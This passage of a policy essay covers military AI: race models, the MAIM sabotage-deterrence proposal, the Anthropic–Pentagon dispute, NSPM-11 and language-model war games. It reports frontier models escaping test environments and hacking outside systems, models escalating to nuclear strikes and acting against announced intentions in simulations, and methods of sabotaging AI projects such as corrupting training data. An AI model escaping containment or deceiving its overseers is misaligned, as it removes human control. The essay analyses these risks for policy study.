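If enmity falls to 0.5, A can double its safety level to 0.6. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so trying to win would be worth less than 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B has no reason to lower its safety, and the risk of disaster drops to 40%. The risk is much higher in a closer race. If B's capability were 0.75, A's lead would be only 0.05, and the risk at full enmity would be 95%.

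The table gives the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have, with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

(For teams that know only their own capability, the paper's printed formula gives higher figures than the integral behind it. The table follows the integral.)

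More enmity between teams raises the risk in every column. Adding teams also raises it in these examples, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it more likely that a strong and therefore careful team will win. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

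A national crash programme could raise or lower the risk. Merging several American companies into one would lower it by reducing the number of teams, but if the programme also convinced China that America was seeking domination, greater enmity would raise it. When every team knows the others' capabilities, going from five teams at an enmity of 0.5 to two teams at full enmity would leave the risk at about 67%.

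The model also supports one argument for racing. If A's lead over B grew from 0.3 to 0.6, the risk at full enmity would fall from 70% to 40%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in June 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe. This works only if China doesn't speed up in response and the United States uses the time for safety work. A crash programme with no safety conditions would not guarantee that work.

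The model is not specifically military, and its teams could just as well be companies. Military purpose matters because it probably raises enmity between the teams. A company that loses a market can try again, but a defeated country may not be able to. The model's percentages are not forecasts. It leaves out second chances and rules that bind everyone, and it assumes that all the teams understand the danger.

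### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that starts an AI race endangers itself in three ways.

The United States might lose an AI race, since at most one country can win. This is a sound objection to racing for national advantage, but losing would be catastrophic only if the winner could dominate everyone else. Political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear arsenal. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

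A race could also start a war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have only imprecise tests for measuring AI capability, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. A government might also attack first if it feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

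Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a government would start a war for this purpose alone. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders might take a similar risk if they saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

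Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the newest and worst danger. Racing takes time and money away from alignment research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share safety work and for the public to debate the risks. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. The argument applies to a commercial race too, but governments can regulate companies on their own territory, while nobody can easily impose rules on two rival states.

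Their preferred remedy is for countries to share alignment research, even without an agreement. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but those locks did not make the weapons more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.

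### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. They also oppose a Manhattan Project, but they argue that voluntary pauses by industry would not solve the problem, because governments would still see AI as a means to military dominance. Some campaigners want developers to stop once a model can hack or operate on its own, but armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check that others have stopped, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

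This argument is convincing about a voluntary pause, though it understates how much armed forces depend on companies. If no company trained a stronger model, the Pentagon would have to build its own. That would take a programme much like the one the commission proposed, and probably years. A pause by industry could slow military competition in the meantime, even if it could not end it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a crash programme to provoke an attack. Satellites would spot the site, and many of the best researchers to staff it would be Chinese citizens. Beijing would have reason to stop the programme because the United States could dominate China with a superintelligence it controlled, and losing control of one would endanger everyone.

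Hendrycks and colleagues propose to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each side would warn the other that it was ready to disable any project aimed at dominance. It would start with spying and move on to hidden sabotage, for instance by corrupting training data or making processors fail. If that failed, it would escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to physical strikes and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. They think this threat already exists, because projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Burying a data centre, for example, would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

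*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make deterrence more stable by agreeing on what each kind of attack means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. The inspections would help states tell an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

Deterrence needs a clear line, which is seriously difficult to draw for AI. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps, and the same data centre may both serve customers and train new models. A government could attack too early out of anxiety or wait too long out of optimism. Inspections might help, but states willing to accept them could perhaps also agree on limits, which would reduce the need for sabotage.

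Secrecy also undermines deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like ordinary technical faults, partly because they do less diplomatic damage. But a developer that blames a failed training run on faulty hardware has not learned to expect sabotage from its rival. To deter the developer, a government would have to reveal what it could do, which would help the other side fix the weaknesses it planned to exploit.

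Rendall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Physical strikes might do more damage, but they would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power, which could cause the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Better algorithms may eventually let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then there would be too many targets.

Events since the paper appeared offer little evidence that deterrence works. American companies have trained much stronger models, and AI agents now do a good part of the engineering behind new ones, yet no government has openly tried to stop these companies. Rivals may not think the projects are close enough to superintelligence to sabotage, or they may have sabotaged them in secret. The threat of sabotage has not visibly made developers more careful.

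### Is China racing?

Much of the case for the project depends on what China is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

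*Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed the Manhattan Project, partly supports doubts that China is racing to build superintelligence. It describes a strategy in which Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and factories use them and generate data that nobody else has. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so China could gain an economic advantage even if it never trained the world's most capable model. A country with this strategy is certainly competing, but for something other than being first to superintelligence.

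Some evidence points the other way. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) summarises the commission's latest report, which found that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. Chinese companies had also used such chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and other countries, which a new American rule is meant to block. Some Chinese executives also talk about superintelligence, including Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who named it as a goal in September 2025.

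The Chinese military's demand for chips shows that it wants AI, but it could use the chips for drones or intelligence analysis without planning to build superintelligence. China's apparent restraint is also hard to interpret. The commission still finds a large gap in computing power, which it attributes mainly to American export controls. China might be choosing open models and factory data only because it is short of chips, and might race to build superintelligence if it could. On present evidence, a secret Chinese crash programme is possible but unlikely, and what China's leaders would intend if chips became plentiful is unknown.

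### Whether talk of a race can create one

What the United States and China believe about each other can change what each does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing earns more points whatever the other country does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

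They reply that the table leaves out the catastrophic risks that racing creates. Suppose each country that races takes 1.5 points from both countries, because an AI that escapes control endangers everyone. If neither races, each still gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 2.5 and the other gets −1.5. If both race, each gets −1. A government should now do whatever it expects its rival to do, because holding back gets it 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and racing gets it −1 rather than −1.5 if the rival races.

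With these numbers, a government would race if it thought its rival was more likely than not to race. A report that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would make it race, even if the report were wrong. The rival would see it speeding up and could decide to race too. If the penalty were above 2 points per racer, racing would be a mistake whatever the rival did.

Something similar began in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force. The false alarm was not the only cause of the buildup, since the two countries were rivals anyway.

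Nobody has shown that American talk of an AI race has changed Chinese policy. Rendall and colleagues present such an effect as a future danger. The effect inside the United States is easier to see, because the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Companies use the argument too. OpenAI, for instance, opposed some restrictions on training models with copyrighted material, saying they would hurt America's chances against China. It is hard to tell how much fear of China influenced OpenAI's position, since the company would have had a commercial reason to oppose those restrictions anyway.

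## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did not depend on the Pentagon's money. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms because it wanted to keep two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, its family of general-purpose AI models. In response, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The lawsuits that followed revealed how the military version of a commercial model differs from the ordinary one, which is useful evidence on whether having a military customer makes a frontier model less safe.

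### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The $200 million agreement followed in July. The terms for military users always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

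In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials began to ask whether they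 could rely on Claude in the middle of an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company, though he expected it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

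On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." Officials who seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been close to signing a contract with it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes, but they rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans and said it would keep its own safety layer around the models. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called that layer "safety theater". His opinion needs some discounting because he was a competitor who had just lost the business. But the Pentagon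 can weaken the weapons clause by rewriting its own policy, without asking OpenAI.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle.

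During the lawsuit, the government backed away from that warning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Once Claude Gov is running on government systems, it does not change, and Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company, but she concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that she made an earlier order against the ban permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

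The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision, since Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority counted such training as manipulation even if the motive is good. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being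 called a national security threat.

Henderson's objection is serious. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading a defence secretary could designate any of them. There was also little evidence of actual refusals. The one refusal that government lawyers cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

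The majority's worry still has some basis. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two bans on a model already in use, but it could have trained the next version to refuse the banned uses. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, but tests can miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That is true of every frontier model, so it doesn't explain why the government should remove Claude and keep the others. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model would remove Anthropic's restrictions but not the unpredictability.

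On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

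The appeals ruling stands for now, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that use Claude in federal work risk breaching their contracts. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had used Claude to support American operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, but RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists it among the uses that Anthropic had allowed.

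### Who should decide

The government's case begins with democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but have no vote on who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier that takes the work and then reserves control over lawful military uses, which leaves commanders unsure what their software will do.

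As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. This is a good practical argument against case-by-case exceptions, but a weaker one against the bans themselves, which an officer would know about in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond its usage terms.

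Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic knows how its own models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. Tests could in principle settle that claim, and if a later model were reliable enough, this reason for refusing would no longer apply.

Amodei also argued that AI makes possible a degree of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. This argument doesn't depend on whether Claude makes mistakes, so Anthropic's knowledge of the model gives it no special authority here. The question is political, and Congress is better placed to decide it. A company can still decline to sell something while Congress decides, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

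The government should have given more weight to Anthropic's judgment of its model's reliability. Companies usually have a reason to hide their products' defects, but Anthropic pointed one out at the risk of losing a customer. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Their silence is poor evidence that their models are more reliable. If the government punishes a supplier for warning about a defect, other suppliers will learn to keep quiet about theirs. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of leading AI companies expressed a similar fear that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's risks openly.

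### Memorandum 11

While the cases were going on, Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum.

Trump told these agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors and catch up with what the public can use.

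Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can meet these requirements through contract clauses "or other means".

The third order requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. A single refusal would presumably not meet that standard. Agencies may grant waivers for up to a year at a time, for instance when an operation depends on the company's product, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

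The rule on control forbids a power that Anthropic turned out not to have over Claude Gov. It matters more for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, where the company could change it quickly. The rule is reasonable, because no army wants its software to change during a battle, but it also creates a safety risk. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would need official approval before repairing it, and could not switch off a system that was doing harm. The government would have to notice the problem and act instead. The memorandum does require agencies to buy systems that they can monitor and correct, and to develop standard tests for them, so safety depends heavily on the quality of those tests.

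It is unclear whether training a model to refuse certain requests would count as preventing the use of a system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the memorandum settles who controls a model after delivery but not who decides which uses are lawful. Trump's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance does not answer Amodei's point that the law is out of date. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls such commitments lip service. The Pentagon also had 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, the policy that OpenAI's weapons clause relies on.

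### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over both uses by law. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, kill with autonomous weapons without a person's authorisation, or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Two other measures also deal with military AI: the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act and the Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation, which sets Pentagon policy. All three are still proposals, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

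A ban passed by Congress would work well with the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic rejected. Making a use unlawful would remove it from the contracts of all suppliers that had accepted the clause, so no company would lose business for being the most cautious. A president also could not undo the ban with a memorandum. But a ban would cover only particular uses and would not set a minimum reliability for models doing work that remains legal, such as suggesting targets for an officer to approve.

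### Has military adoption lowered safety standards?

Some critics think the real damage is to reliability. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race has let AI into defence without the tests that other dangerous technology must pass. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. He thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Nobody has made that decision for AI. They say that companies and AI safety organisations have taken on that role and changed the meaning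 of established terms. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. AI developers have applied the term to general claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

The older approach attaches numbers to such claims. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed, from 1–10% at the lowest level to 0.001–0.01% at the highest. Even the upper limit for the highest level, one failure in 10,000, is hard to demonstrate. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.01% with that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure, and nobody has that many for a model that helps choose targets in a war.

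The Anthropic case supports part of this argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, evaluators test Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in ways that people don't and that are hard to predict. The court's account of the tests mentions no failure rate that Claude had to stay below. The 18-month clearance process assessed whether Anthropic could handle secrets, which has little to do with whether Claude makes mistakes.

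The claim that standards have fallen is harder to establish, because it requires that a higher standard once applied. Commercial language models never met the engineers' levels, so military adoption can't have lowered their standard. But the armed forces may have lowered the standard they apply to their own equipment. Khlaaf and Myers West's example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate models like Claude. It tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid" experimentation. This is evidence that officials chose quick tests over thorough ones, but not of how much more often the resulting systems fail.

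The paper also puts most of the blame on AI companies, which fits this dispute badly. Anthropic said its model was not ready for a task, and the Pentagon insisted on having the option to use it anyway. Anthropic was otherwise a willing supplier that sought military work and allowed Claude to be used in offensive cyber operations. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the risk that AI systems will act on their own as speculation, a position that is harder to defend since frontier models broke out of their test environments this summer.

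Starr's division of labour is awkward for both sides. Anthropic, as a technologist, set limits that elected institutions had not. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use, but did not say what failure rate would make a model unfit for a particular use.

### What the Pentagon changed

Lin's order makes it possible to compare the military and civilian versions of Claude as they stood in January 2026.

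| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors it to national security work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in | Records a risk score that Anthropic can't see, and can't step in |
| Permitted uses | Standard usage policy | Fewer restrictions, with offensive cyber operations allowed and the two bans kept |

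The military version had weaker protection against misuse by its own users. Some of this is unavoidable, because an intelligence agency can't let a company read its secret prompts, and an army has little use for a model that refuses to discuss weapons. Neither ruling describes Anthropic weakening the commercial model to suit the Pentagon or rushing a release for it. In this case, military and civilian customers could have separate versions with different safeguards and permitted uses, though both versions had the same underlying capability.

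The clearest example of the government changing the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial models involved tightening them. In June, acting as a regulator rather than a customer, it put export controls on two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials worried that the models' security restrictions could be bypassed. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the government lifted the controls a few weeks later, after it and Anthropic agreed on guardrails.

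The Pentagon had more power over Anthropic than its spending alone would have given it. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, mainly because contractors would have to drop Claude too. That is at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Anthropic had reason to choose a high estimate because it was seeking an injunction, and in November investors still valued it at close to $2 trillion with one designation in force. The company kept its two bans despite the pressure. A smaller developer that sold mostly to defence contractors would have found it much harder to refuse, and might have given up safeguards as well as restrictions on use.

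## War games with language models, and AI near nuclear weapons

Anthropic refused to let Claude kill without human supervision because it thought the model made too many mistakes. Mistakes by an autonomous weapon could kill civilians or lose a battle, which is far short of a catastrophe. Military use of AI would cause a catastrophe only if AI killed millions of people directly or helped start a war that did. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examined both possibilities, using a threshold of one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach that threshold soon, but that AI in or around nuclear forces could.

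### Could drone swarms kill a million people?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons warn of swarms of small, cheap drones that each find and kill one person with a small explosive charge. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has suggested such a drone could cost as little as $100. If half of them succeeded, and transport doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A single American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million.

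Money is therefore not the main obstacle. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could make enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, although consumers bought about five million civilian drones in 2020. The Pentagon now plans to buy millions of attack drones, so that forecast is badly out of date. At the Army's expected price of about $2,900 a drone, Aguirre's method puts the cost of killing a million people at $11.6 billion, less than the Pentagon requested for uncrewed systems in a single year.

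The other obstacles are still serious. Tiny drones have too little power and range to do much more than reconnaissance, while larger ones need ships, trucks or aircraft to bring them close to their targets. People would take shelter once an attack began, so a success rate of one half looks too high. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack this large unnoticed, and a state that could manage it would often already have nuclear weapons. The drone expert Zachary Kallenborn thinks a swarm might match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not a modern thermonuclear weapon. Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks swarms could kill on a global scale only if drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind and armed forces adopted swarms as a strategic weapon.

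Maas and colleagues leave two exceptions open. Drones could spread a biological or chemical agent, though the agent would then cause most of the deaths. A government could also use drones against its own population, where range and delivery would matter less because a regime that controls the territory could carry out a massacre over months.

### Six ways AI could help to start a nuclear war

Nuclear arsenals can already kill on this scale. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Some climate scientists calculate that even 100 bombs on cities would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years, which could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though other researchers dispute such models. AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe just by making nuclear weapons more likely to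 be used, and Maas and colleagues describe six ways this could happen.

- AI could authorise launches or choose targets, so that a false alarm led to an attack before anyone checked it. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system that could launch its arsenal semi-automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. It still had a small human crew.
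- AI could speed up a conflict until leaders had too little time to think. Exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI could have the same effect, even if the rival had never deployed it.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electrical grids, intelligence databases or the vehicles that carry warheads.
- AI could fill the information that leaders rely on with convincing fakes. A third party could use them to set two nuclear powers against each other.
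- Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear command systems. An attack meant only for conventional forces might hit equipment that serves both, and look like preparation for a nuclear strike.
- AI could help one side find the other's hidden weapons, for instance with underwater drones that follow submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons might use them first.

Few governments seem to want the first of these routes, and the other five do not require giving AI control of a weapon. The hacking route has become more plausible since 2023 because frontier models have broken into outside computer systems while being tested. The chapter shows how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, but it gives no probabilities.

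### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried to find out how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All the agents in a game ran on the same model. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

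The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.21% of its actions were nuclear. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and once gave as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 with safety training and Claude 2 never used them.

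Unlike that experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopath" types made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor at imitating particular people.

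*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer, much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

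At least one player crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one reached the level of threatening a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves.

For the 95% figure, Payne counts every choice at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two higher options are described as threats rather than attacks. The share of games in which a player actually used a nuclear weapon against the enemy may therefore be somewhat lower.

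GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most worrying result for anyone who tests models before buying them, because an evaluator who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. In those games, it crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%.

### How much the rules mattered

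Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack had little effect on territory until a player crossed the tactical threshold. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they saw the results of each turn and could learn what worked. A concession usually meant losing territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one.

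The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, all options had to be considered if the alternative was the destruction of the state. Payne acknowledges that these scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so the deadline alone may not explain why GPT-5.2's behavior changed.

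The game also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the player responsible knew it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* based its deliberately absurd headline on that finding, to show how easily readers could draw too much from the study. Simulating accidents is reasonable, since real crises have them, but Payne chose their probability.

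Two later studies suggest that the set-up accounts for much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players write their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran each version only a few times. They also changed both the aims and the menu of options from Payne's design, so they cannot tell which change mattered.

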